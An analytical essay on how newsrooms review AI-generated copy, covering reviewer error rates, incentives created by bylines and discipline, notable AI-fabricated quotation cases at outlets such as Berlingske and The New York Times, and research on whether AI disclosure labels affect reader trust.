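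The Norwegian study is small and based entirely on interviews. Reisjå was on leave from NRK and had previously worked at VG. This helped her gain access but, as the researchers acknowledge, carried a risk of bias. The study can't show how much AI influenced the election coverage as a whole.

### Time, independence and expertise

Reisjå and Løvlie identify three conditions behind the economics journalist's catch. The journalist needed time to look through the quiz, the intern had to trust a colleague's knowledge and routines, and the newsroom had to employ someone with the relevant expertise. They worry about trust because the colleague might also be using AI. Dagbladet's quiz maker knew that colleagues had checked his work but not whether they had used AI to do it. Besides time and expertise, review therefore needs a second opinion that is independent of the first.

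An example with invented percentages illustrates how much the independence of a second check matters. Suppose 100 drafts each contain a serious error, and the desk editor catches 70% of them, leaving 30. A colleague who checks independently and catches 70% of the remaining errors finds 21, so 9 get through. If the colleague instead runs the drafts through the AI that wrote them, and it catches only 20% of the remaining errors, 24 get through. For any two checks, if the first catches a share *a* of the errors and the second catches a share *b* of those left, the share that gets through is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

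| First check | Second check | Faulty drafts published, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% | None | 30 |
| Catches 70% | Independent colleague catches 70% of the rest | 9 |
| Catches 70% | Same AI catches 20% of the rest | 24 |
| Catches 50% in a hurry | Independent colleague, also in a hurry, catches 50% of the rest | 25 |

In this example, rushing both checks does about as much damage as losing the independence of one. Two people can also lack independence without using AI. If neither knows economic policy, both will probably miss "working capital", and a third reader with the same gap won't help much.

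Dagbladet's quiz maker used two AI systems, a partial remedy because they are less likely to make the same mistake than one system consulted twice. But he double-checked the facts only where the systems disagreed, so he would have taken a shared error as confirmation. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) raises a more basic objection to using AI to check AI, which is that someone also has to verify the checks. Because a person is accountable for the result, a person has to do the final check.

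A newsroom that meets all three conditions can later stop meeting them, because people who leave a task to AI may stop developing the expertise to review the AI's work.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 70% in the example may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. Two independent checks that each caught 30% would let 49 of the 100 faulty drafts through. Messages to patients aren't news stories, but the physicians' medical expertise alone evidently wasn't enough to catch most of the errors.

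The physicians missed omissions at about the same rate as factual errors, but in the paper's own tests, AI systems that judged clinical notes missed omissions in particular. Five types of remedy, including rewording the prompts and combining several votes, failed to make the systems usable for checking single notes. An AI second reader might therefore help find unsupported statements in the library story, but an editor shouldn't expect it to notice that the story leaves out the roof.

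Human reviewers may catch more AI errors when they are told what to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any specific type of hallucination. They rarely noticed false citations, and one did only because the mistake was in their own name. When the researchers gave them a list of possible errors, specific types of hallucination were among the problems they identified most often. A newsroom could likewise tell editors to trace every quotation instead of asking them to read AI copy carefully.

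A better interface may not make reviewers' decisions more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of AI agents using a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. An editor's confidence after a review is therefore weak evidence that the story is correct.

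### Rarer errors and better models

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but editors may miss a larger share of them, because people tend to overlook what they are looking for more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those on average, even though the researchers had told them the proportion beforehand. Taking the majority opinion of several students slightly raised the miss rate, because most of them made the same mistake.

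The majority result doesn't apply directly to newsrooms, where one reader's objection can stop a story. In that case, more readers help as long as they don't all miss the same errors. Looking for a false quotation also differs from looking for a cancerous cell because an editor can consult a source instead of relying on what they see. The prevalence effect probably matters most when editors review AI text by reading it for anything that looks wrong.

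Better models can reduce the number of published errors even if editors miss a much larger share of the mistakes. Suppose an older model makes a mistake in 100 of 1,000 drafts and editors miss 30% of them. They publish 30 errors. If a newer model makes a mistake in only 20 drafts and editors miss half, they publish 10. But the editors now find one mistake in every hundred drafts instead of seven. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon which found that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

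*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that review depends heavily on what reviewers believe about the tool. A reviewer weighs the minutes spent checking against the minutes needed to deal with an error later. Let *q* be the chance that a draft contains an error, *k* the average time needed to find an error if there is one, *r* the time needed to fix it, and *c* the time lost if it is missed. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds a threshold *t* = *k*/(*c* − *r*), and the best checking time is *k* × ln(*q*/*t*).

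In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it counts as a loss of 600 minutes, so the threshold is about 0.85%. A reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of error and about four minutes on one with a 2% chance. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts are published with an error. A more accurate tool saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce published errors until its error rate falls below the threshold.

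Misplaced trust changes the result sharply. If the tool makes errors in 10% of drafts but the reviewer believes the figure is 1%, the best checking time appears to be about 50 seconds, and roughly 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. Lijo also calculates that, to justify giving up checking in this example, a newsroom would need 352 checked drafts in a row with no errors found to be 95% confident that the tool's error rate was below the threshold.

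Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that compared the figures in AI-written briefs with company filings. Given the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. Given a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Lijo points out that this is not direct evidence about people. The model's logic is the relevant part for editors, and it suggests that a tool's reputation for accuracy can do harm if it exceeds the tool's accuracy on the newsroom's own work.

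### Errors that passed review

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times wrongly quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, according to the editors' note that Willison (2026) reproduced. The editors said the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, should have checked what the tool returned.

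*The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* recounts that the false quotation ran on page A7 and stayed online until 1 May. A reader seems to have spotted the problem long before then, in a reply to the reporter's post on the social network Bluesky the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. An editor who knew Canadian politics could easily have found the quotation convincing, because it was a summary of Poilievre's views. Expertise helps editors catch statements that sound wrong for the speaker, but when a quotation sounds right, somebody has to find the speech to check it.

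Fake freelancers exploit a different gap, because editors usually check what an article claims but may take for granted that its author exists. On 7 April 2026, the Mississippi Free Press published an opinion column about the gig economy. Press Gazette reported that the column was AI-written and that its author "was not who they claimed to be". *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the outlet suspected nothing until the author submitted an invoice in a different name. Wired had uncovered a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way in 2025.

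The invoices worked as a check because they contained information from outside the text. A fraudster can use AI to polish an article indefinitely, but has to give a name that will get them paid. These outlets received the invoices after publication. They could have caught the fraud sooner by confirming the writers' identities when they commissioned the articles.

*The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth by the journalist and filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes before it came out in May 2026, far more editing than a newspaper could provide. Rosenbaum (2026) admitted in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the book still contained 26 faulty quotations. The editors and proofreaders had challenged citations and caught obvious mistakes, such as dead web addresses and quotations without a source, but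 they missed some errors that read cleanly.

This account comes from Rosenbaum, who has an interest in showing that the editing was thorough. But it fits the kind of error involved. Fact-checkers have traditionally assumed that writers copy direct quotations word for word, so they may look for a source without comparing every word. One person quoted told The New York Times (2026) that the words would be acceptable as a description of their work, but that to their knowledge they had never used the phrase. The problem came to light when a Times reporter asked Rosenbaum for the source of one quotation.

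More layers of review can also create false confidence if each reviewer relies on the others. In 2025, at least two American newspapers published "Heat Index", a syndicated section that quoted a Cornell University food anthropologist who doesn't seem to exist. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025) lists the people who should have stopped it: the writer, editors at King Features, which supplied the section, and staff at the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. The writer admitted to missing things. A Sun-Times spokesperson said the paper's newsroom had not created or approved the content, so one apparent layer of review may not have existed.

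McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, uses an AI tool to turn staff stories into versions for different audiences, and requires the original reporters to review them. In one Bee article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, the reporters missed a sentence that confused the experiences of different accusers. Columbia Journalism Review suggests that the tool may have added to the reporters' work instead of reducing it. If so, they may not have had enough time to catch the error, even though they knew the story well.

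Short texts are quicker to check, but review can still miss errors in them. When The Daily Beast experimented with using AI, under guardrails, to write its 150-word news summaries, called "cheats", an error got through, as Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

### Errors caught before publication

These failures are easy to find because somebody published them. Successful review leaves much less evidence. Few people outside TV2 would have known about "working capital" if the intern hadn't told the researchers, and a newsroom has little reason to announce that an editor deleted a false quotation before publication.

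Lists of AI errors undercount the faulty drafts that editors catch. Tobitt mentions that commissioning editors sometimes expose fake journalists before publication, but the tracker mainly collects cases where something went wrong. Suppose one newsroom catches 95 of 100 faulty drafts and publishes the other five, while another has only three faulty drafts and publishes them all. The first would look worse on such a list, although its editors did a much better job. The lists also leave out published errors that nobody has noticed, so they can't show how often review succeeds or fails.

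One freelancer's case allows a rough comparison between editors. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, became suspicious of the freelancer's pitch and began to investigate. Nuñez (2026) reports in *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* that the freelancer had already published fake stories in major newsrooms. Hune-Brown asked questions about the writer when The Local had neither a finished article nor a deadline for publishing it.

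## Bylines, corrections and discipline as reasons to check

Hune-Brown had time to investigate one freelancer, but an editor on deadline often has to trust that the reporter has checked the story. The editor can do so partly because the reporter would suffer if it were wrong. If the library story gets the vote wrong, the clerk will complain, the paper will publish a correction, and colleagues will remember whose byline was on the story. A reporter who expects these consequences has a reason to check the vote with the clerk before the story runs.

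### From the byline to the correction

The byline on a story names the person responsible for it. It puts pressure on the reporter only if somebody, often an outsider, notices an error. A reader told The New York Times that a book review resembled an earlier one in The Guardian. The freelance reviewer then admitted that an AI tool had put Guardian material into his draft, according to Tobitt, who keeps Press Gazette's list of such cases.

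The outlet also has to correct the error in public, which is far from certain. Research from 2007 suggested that daily newspapers published corrections for fewer than 2% of articles with factual errors. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) reported in *Erroneous AI* (2026) that the Sacramento Bee deleted a sentence without a correction after someone noticed that the AI version of a story had confused a congressman's accusers. This apparently breached the policy of the paper's owner, McClatchy. A McClatchy executive said an editor had found the attribution unclear. Readers who had already seen the false sentence would not have learned from the deletion that it was wrong.

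A byline gives someone a reason to check a story only if it names the person who did the work. In September 2026, Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter in Cleveland, found her name on a Cleveland.com story published during her honeymoon. She had not written the story or had a chance to check it, but her reputation depended on it for a few days. The site moved the story to its "Express Desk", which uses AI tools, and said it had added her byline in error.

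Some stories have no named author. The Baltimore Sun published two AI-generated political analyses with a note in place of a byline, saying that staff members had reviewed them. Baltimore Brew's *Union denounces AI-generated news stories* (2026) shows that one of the analyses called Donald Trump "former President" while he was in office. The unnamed reviewers had little reputation at stake. Other stories carry the name of an invented author, who has no reputation to lose. Tobitt reports that OpenAI found an operation from Iran had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven fake bylines.

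Even a real reporter's byline can be little assurance that a story was checked carefully. Waugh (2026) found in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one reporter at the business site produces more than 50 stories a day with AI, which is too many for anyone to check with much care.

### When skipping the check pays

Let *S* be the value of the time a writer saves by not checking AI output, *p* the chance that skipping the check leads to public exposure, and *L* what the writer would then lose. A writer acting only out of narrow self-interest would skip the check when *S* > *p* × *L*.

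Exposure requires both an error and someone who notices it. Suppose that 5% of unchecked drafts contain a serious error and that readers or rivals notice 4% of those errors. Then *p* is 0.2%, or one story in 500. The table applies this to a staff reporter, who could lose their career, and to an occasional contributor, such as a business owner who writes two columns a year. All the figures are invented.

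| | Staff reporter | Occasional contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hour saved (*S*) | $40 | $40 |
| Chance of exposure (*p*) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Writer's loss if exposed (*L*) | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | $200 | $4 |
| Does skipping the check pay? | No | Yes |

The reporter should check if the chance of exposure is above 0.04%, while the contributor should check only if it is above 2%, a threshold 50 times as high. Reputation therefore barely affects the contributor, even if an editor relies on it to keep both of them careful.

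The reporter may not learn this from experience. If they file 200 unchecked stories in a year, they save time worth $8,000 but run a 33% risk of losing $100,000, which is a bad trade. They also have a 67% chance of getting through the year without trouble, and if they do, they may conclude that the habit is safe.

A better tool further weakens the incentive to check. If only 0.5% of unchecked drafts contain a serious error, the reporter's expected loss falls to $20, less than the hour is worth. Even a reporter with a career at stake then does better by skipping the check, although some stories will still run with serious errors.

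Guest columnists most resemble the contributor in the table. In August 2026, the Financial Times added a note to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, saying he had broken its rules by using AI to condense a longer draft. The same month, the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed he had used AI on a column for The Wall Street Journal. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message." Neither man depends on newspaper columns for a living.

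The Journal saw nothing to punish. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the paper lets opinion authors use AI without telling readers. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said a piece should reflect the author's original argument and the author should have the standing to make it. This is a fair test of whether the opinion is genuine, since people read such a column to find out what Druckenmiller thinks, but it gives him no reason to check a figure the software supplied.

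*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found that opinion pieces in The Washington Post, The New York Times and the Journal were 6.4 times more likely than news articles in the same papers to contain AI-generated content. That fits the calculation, but contributors may also be less familiar with the rules, or may not think the rules cover polishing their prose with AI. Most contributors still seem to write their own columns. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reposted a Semafor analysis that used an AI detector on 310 guest submissions from one month. The detector labelled 10 as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated.

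### A reputation that everyone shares

The table leaves out what exposure costs the outlet. If a scandal costs it $50,000, each unchecked story costs it $100 on average. The contributor comes out $36 ahead by skipping the check, while the owner and staff, who did nothing wrong, bear a much larger expected loss. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality.

Readers often blame the outlet first. When Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, suspected that AI had written much of a guest article on the Australian news site Crikey, he wrote, "Shame on you, @crikey_news." Crikey was easy to criticize because it had announced in 2024 that it would ban AI-generated news, which it called "unhuman slop" (UTS, 2024).

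Writers know that misusing AI can damage their publication and colleagues as well as themselves. Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, a former editor-in-chief of the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel, admitted in June 2026 to using AI to compose opinion pieces and said he had damaged the paper's reputation and his own, according to DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026). Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled* records that when a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica apologised for printing false quotations, he made clear that his co-author, who "trusted me to provide accurate quotes", was not to blame.

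Careless AI use can damage the whole newsroom's reputation, so journalists have a reason to object to it even when their own stories are sound. After The Washington Post released AI-generated podcasts, its journalists complained about errors in them. "These errors are a threat to the core of what we do," one wrote on the newsroom's messaging system, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Management had chosen the podcasts, but they appeared under the same masthead as the reporters' work.

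Outlets also rely on one another's reputations. Canadian outlets published more than two dozen pieces by "Daniel Robson", a writer who was apparently AI-generated. Les Perreaux, editor-in-chief of the magazine Policy Options, accepted one of them partly because other Canadian publications had already run his work. Tobitt quotes Perreaux calling this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Each editor took the previous byline as evidence that someone else had checked. The Ottawa Citizen, which had published Robson three times, now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person.

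An impostor can also damage a real journalist's reputation. Someone posing as the British freelancer Caroline Williams sold an article to Science magazine, which published it and learned of the deception three months later from Williams's posts warning editors. Williams saw the draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written". She pointed out that if she had pitched to Science afterwards, its editors would understandably have turned her down because of it.

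### What three outlets did

Berlingske, a Danish daily, punished its journalist in the most measured way. In May 2026, it published an article about a report by Denmark's Economic Council on whether purifying drinking water or banning pesticides would be cheaper. The article quoted three experts. A journalist at another newspaper, Information, couldn't find two of them. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) explains that the third was a real researcher, but he worked at a different university from the one named in the article and had never spoken to Berlingske.

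The article also misquoted the report. The council had written that purification would have to become much cheaper to be preferable to a ban, "despite uncertainty in both estimates", but Berlingske's quotation left out the uncertainty. A reader could have found the misquotation entirely convincing, since the main point was right.

The invented experts came from an internal AI tool. According to Tobitt, the tool was supposed to summarise expert quotations from an earlier Berlingske article, but that article was missing from the material, so the tool made up its results. Comparing the output with the earlier article would have exposed the problem in minutes. Berlingske's rules allowed journalists to use AI for research and summaries but not to produce articles directly, and required a journalist to work on its output.

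Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. Tom Jensen, the editor-in-chief, said it would be self-deception to deny that the case weakened the paper's reputation and credibility (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*). Jensen then had an outside consultant review everything else the journalist had published that year.

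The consultant found no further errors caused by breaches of the AI rules. Four other articles contained small mistakes unrelated to AI, which Berlingske said it would correct. On 26 June, Jensen announced that the journalist could return to work. He said the paper had dealt with the personnel consequences and apologised again to readers and subscribers, according to Greger (2026) in *Berlingske-journalist får komme tilbake på jobb*.

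The review let Berlingske tell whether the disastrous article was an isolated case or part of a habit. It also meant that the decision didn't rest entirely with editors who had just been embarrassed. But an outside reviewer can detect an invented person much more easily than a story whose angle came from a chatbot, so the result is better evidence about false quotations than about whether journalists delegate their judgement to AI.

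Crikey acted against a much milder use of AI. Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister, had written a series for Crikey about ethical influence. The day after Walsh's complaint, editor-in-chief Sophie Black announced that Tarnawsky had confirmed using ChatGPT. Tarnawsky said she had used it to proofread, suggest subheadings and sometimes offer better phrasing, but not to write the article. Crikey took down that article and three earlier ones because its guidelines prohibited AI.

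Black also accepted part of the blame because Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky the guidelines before she submitted the article. Contributors can't be deterred from breaking a rule they haven't been told about. Another Australian publication, The Saturday Paper, kept an article of hers online and added a note about her limited use of ChatGPT, although its publisher doesn't allow AI to produce its journalism either.

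The Washington Sun announced on 7 December 2026 that it had found "a number of recent stories" that broke its AI policy, which permits AI for research but not for writing or editing. The outlet took down some stories, edited others to remove "any suspected AI-generated content", and replaced at least one with an editor's note, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*. Removing suspicious sentences brings a story into line with the policy without establishing whether the remaining sentences are true, because a writer can put a chatbot's false claim into their own words.

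Across the industry, the penalties vary widely and don't closely follow the harm to readers.

| Outlet | What went wrong | What happened to the text | What happened to the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | False quotations from a real engineer | The site retracted the story | The site fired the reporter |
| Berlingske | Invented people and quotations | The paper removed seven paragraphs | The paper suspended the journalist, who later returned |
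| The New York Times | Guardian material in a book review | The paper added an editor's note | The paper stopped using the freelancer |
| Tagesspiegel | Undisclosed AI in opinion columns | The paper took several offline | The paper halted the columns until further notice |
| Crikey | AI used for proofreading and phrasing | The site removed four articles | The editor named the breach and admitted not sending the rules |

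Ars Technica and Berlingske dealt with similar offences, but one journalist lost the job and the other got it back. Employment law or the journalists' records may explain the difference. The different outcomes still make *L* hard to estimate for someone deciding whether to check a quotation.

People in the news industry also disagree about whether some of this conduct is wrong. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung removed a German state premier's AI-assisted guest column. Mathias Döpfner, the head of the media company Axel Springer, then had an AI write a polemic against the decision and published it under his own name. Colleagues' disapproval deters journalists less if the head of a large employer publicly mocks it.

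### Taking the name off

Some journalists have protected their reputations by withholding their names. Earlier in 2026, McClatchy introduced a story-rewriting tool called a Content Scaling Agent. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that staff at the Sacramento Bee found out about the tool when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own piece. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter there, said management seemed to have given little or no thought to how the tool "might affect our reputations as journalists".

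Reporters in McClatchy's unionised newsrooms demanded that the company keep their names off the AI versions. Managers in many newsrooms agreed and instead put editors' names on these articles, along with a notice about the use of AI.

This byline strike spared reporters the blame for text they hadn't written, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. An editor whose name is on the AI version has a new reason to read it carefully. But the reporter who did the interviews is the person most likely to notice that the text mixes up two accusers, and now has less to lose if the error gets through. Ideally, the editor would answer for the article and still give the reporter time to check it.

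Journalists don't want their names removed from everything the tool touches. In *What We're Reading*, Phillips quotes a Northwest Labor Press account of a Tacoma News Tribune reporter's feature about a man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar. A few weeks after the reporter wrote it, a colleague came across a rewritten version without the reporter's byline. A byline gives credit as well as responsibility, so removing it protected the reporter from the tool's mistakes but also hid whose reporting it was.

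Journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Kent Ravenna Record-Courier in Ohio announced that they would withhold their bylines from stories with the DeeperDive chatbot placed alongside them. The newspaper company USA Today Co. uses the chatbot to generate summaries of its papers' coverage on their websites. The action was to last 14 days from 28 October 2026, including the November election. The journalists said they had a right to withhold their bylines for reasons of journalistic integrity, according to the NewsGuild-CWA's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026).

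The NewsGuild, the journalists' union and a party to the dispute, says that DeeperDive has invented facts and that it breaks the company's own rule requiring a person to review AI content before publication. In October, the chatbot gave the name of the reporter covering a murder case in place of the suspect's.

If the union is right that nobody reviews the summaries, no byline could prevent such an error, because reputation works by making a person check before publication. Withholding the reporters' names could pressure the company to add a reviewer, but until then it only tells readers that those reporters were not responsible.

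### Who takes the blame

The New York Times could fairly blame its reporter for the false Poilievre quotation, since the reporter only had to find the speech to check it. Blaming reporters is harder to justify when management chooses the tool. McClatchy told its journalists that the Content Scaling Agent "does not add, change, or invent facts", according to CJR. This gave them a reason to trust the tool, but the company still relied on them to catch errors. When the Sacramento Bee's article turned out to have a problem, the executive Greg Farmer pointed out that "our journalists reviewed this article before publication and confirmed it was factual".

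In terms of the earlier calculation, the company receives much of *S*, the value of the time saved, while the reporter risks *L*. Management then has too little reason to slow down, and the reporter may be unable to refuse. Buchanan (2026), in *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers*, reports that unions at five McClatchy papers in Washington and Idaho say the company now requires reporters to use an AI tool that has made errors. If the tool is compulsory, reporters can't protect their reputations by writing the second version by hand.

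Some editors have taken the blame themselves. In 2024, a new reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a small Wyoming newspaper, published false quotations generated by AI. The editor, Chris Bacon, wrote that catching the apparent error "was my job", even if a rookie had made it, according to Fortune (2024). The German Press Council, the self-regulatory body for print and online media, also holds newsrooms fully responsible for everything they publish, however they produced it.

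A paper can discipline a reporter for not comparing a quotation with its source and still ask who bought the tool, who described it as safe and whether anyone had time to check. Public notices about AI errors tend to cover only the reporter's failure. Blaming the software is even less useful. When the Dutch newspaper NRC found false quotations in blog posts by its former editor-in-chief, Peter Vandermeersch, he said he had fallen "into the trap of hallucinations". CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), by one of the people he had misquoted, objected that there is little accountability in blaming a chatbot.

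### Deterrence and concealment

Punishment can deter journalists only from risks they know they are taking. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, had a great deal to lose. He covered AI for a living, and his outlet had warned about over-reliance for years. While ill and rushing to finish, he tried to extract quotations from an engineer's blog post with one AI tool, and when that failed he pasted the text into ChatGPT. He ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for the engineer's own words, and didn't realise he was taking a risk.

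Vandermeersch made a similar mistake, although he had even more experience. He summarised reports with AI and worked from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate. A journalist who believes the output is right treats *p* as zero, so no penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile.

Vandermeersch's case also shows how fear of exposure might discourage corrections. NRC found quotations it couldn't verify in 15 of his 53 posts, and the media group Mediahuis suspended him from his role as a fellow after NRC's investigation in March 2026. He said he had realised in late 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations, and that he should have corrected them then but didn't. Fear of embarrassment is a plausible reason, although this is a guess.

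A reporter's incentive to hide an error depends on how much better the outlet treats people who admit errors than people who are caught. Suppose a reporter finds a false quotation in an old story. They would lose $20,000 in standing by admitting it and $100,000 if someone else found it. The reporter would do better to stay silent if the chance of discovery were below 20%. If they would lose only $1,000 by admitting it, that threshold would fall to 1%. An outlet can therefore encourage corrections by being lenient with people who admit errors, without reducing the penalty for those who hide them.

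The Ars Technica case probably sent the opposite message. Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* notes that Edwards was open about what had happened and took responsibility for it, but he still lost his job. However, the error was already public when he explained it, so the case doesn't show how the site would treat a reporter who came forward before anyone noticed.

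Whether discipline encourages checking also depends on what an outlet punishes. If the penalty is for printing a false quotation, a writer can avoid it by checking the quotation. If the penalty is for any use of AI, as at Crikey, a writer who used AI and verified every fact is still at risk. That writer can reduce the risk by not using AI next time or by removing the phrases that make people suspicious, though removing them only hides the AI use.

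Crikey's complete ban is easy to explain to readers and leaves no argument about how much AI help is too much. Ars Technica chose a narrower rule when it revised its guidelines, forbidding reporters to use AI to generate, extract or summarise material they then attribute to a named source. This rule covers the step that went wrong, and an editor can check compliance by asking to see the source's original words.

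These cases can't show whether punishment reduces careless AI use. More scandals followed the firing at Ars Technica, but AI use was also spreading, and there might have been even more scandals without the firing. The audit of American newspapers found that only five of 100 articles flagged as AI-generated disclosed any AI use. Some of the other writers may have been hiding it, and others may not have thought it worth mentioning.

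### Whether readers leave

The calculation used an invented figure of $50,000 for the outlet's loss, and there seems to be no direct evidence of the real figure. To estimate it, a researcher would need subscription records from an outlet such as Berlingske before and after a scandal, and from similar papers that had no scandal. Published accounts of these cases describe apologies and penalties but not cancelled subscriptions.

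No evidence links McClatchy's loss of readers to AI errors. According to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), executives told staff in November 2026 that paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39%. McClatchy was also cutting staff, and the year covered by the figures began before it introduced the rewriting tool. The fall in readership may instead have encouraged the company to use more AI.

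General opinion surveys don't show whether readers would leave an outlet over an AI error. About half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that AI would have a negative effect on news over the next 20 years, and only 10% expected a positive one, TheWrap reports. But people can dislike AI in news without cancelling a subscription over one false quotation, especially if they never hear about it. Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that trust is not built or lost in a single incident.

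Journalists at other outlets do hear about these scandals. A week after the Berlingske case became public, another Danish newspaper, Politiken, published a journalist's call for the whole industry to "pull hard on the handbrake" (*Mediebranchen bør trække hårdt i håndbremsen*, 2026). Politiken had published its own faulty AI-generated fact box a year earlier. An editor can fear such attention from the rest of the trade even if subscribers don't cancel.

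## Telling readers about AI use, and why outlets avoid it

Journalists at rival papers may hear how a colleague produced a bad story, but subscribers usually see only the story. Suppose two local papers cover the library vote with a chatbot's help. One reporter checks the draft against the recording and calls the clerk, while the other files it unread. If the chatbot happened to get everything right, the two stories look equally good, and readers can't tell which paper to reward and which to punish.

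Disclosure means telling readers about AI use, through a label on the story or a general notice. A label reading "made with AI" would be equally true of both papers, so readers would learn that reporters used AI but would still have to guess whether anyone had checked the output.

Most readers expect news outlets to differ in how responsibly they would use AI. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, and 43% expected large differences between outlets while 28% expected small ones. Only 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, and this belief seems to depend on how much people already trust the news. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trusted the news and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it.

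### What a label does to trust

*Or they could just not use it?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) describes early experiments from 2022 in which Longoni and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans to rate headlines by people and by AI. Participants rated the AI headlines as less accurate and were more likely to disbelieve them, whether they were true or false. This looks like a general distrust of anything from AI, which protects readers from false headlines only by making them doubt true ones as well.

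Toff and Simon tested whole articles, asking 1,483 Americans to read one of three stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Software from the start-up HeyWire AI had written all three, and each carried the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. The researchers decided at random which readers would see a label disclosing the use of AI, and kept the articles otherwise identical.

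Readers who saw the label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no label. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The two groups' ratings of the accuracy and fairness of the article itself hardly differed.

The label reduced trust most among people who already trusted the news and those who knew most about how journalists work. It did not change trust among people who distrusted the news. This gives outlets reason to worry, because their subscribers are probably mostly people who already trust the news.

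Toff and Simon also gave some readers a list of the news reports the software had drawn on. Among those readers, the AI label made little difference to trust. A source list lets readers check the story, which a label alone doesn't. However, a list can reassure people who never open the links, and a careless outlet could publish one too.

Making disclosure compulsory doesn't seem to prevent the loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that across 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required.

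### Labels that mention the editor

Readers may dislike AI labels because they assume no person worked on the story. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on showing readers how people and AI shared the work, cites evidence that a simple "AI-generated" label reduces belief in headlines for this reason. If so, a label that also mentions the editor's work should reduce belief less.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this idea. Forty people recruited around a research campus each read 12 short articles in three sessions. ChatGPT had lightly edited some articles and largely written the others. Nobody saw labels in the first session. In the other two, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph with a list of the AI's tasks, a statement that a human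 journalist or editor had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. After each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. The instructions told participants to read the labels, and the researchers excluded six people who had not noticed or read at least one of them.

| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
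|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
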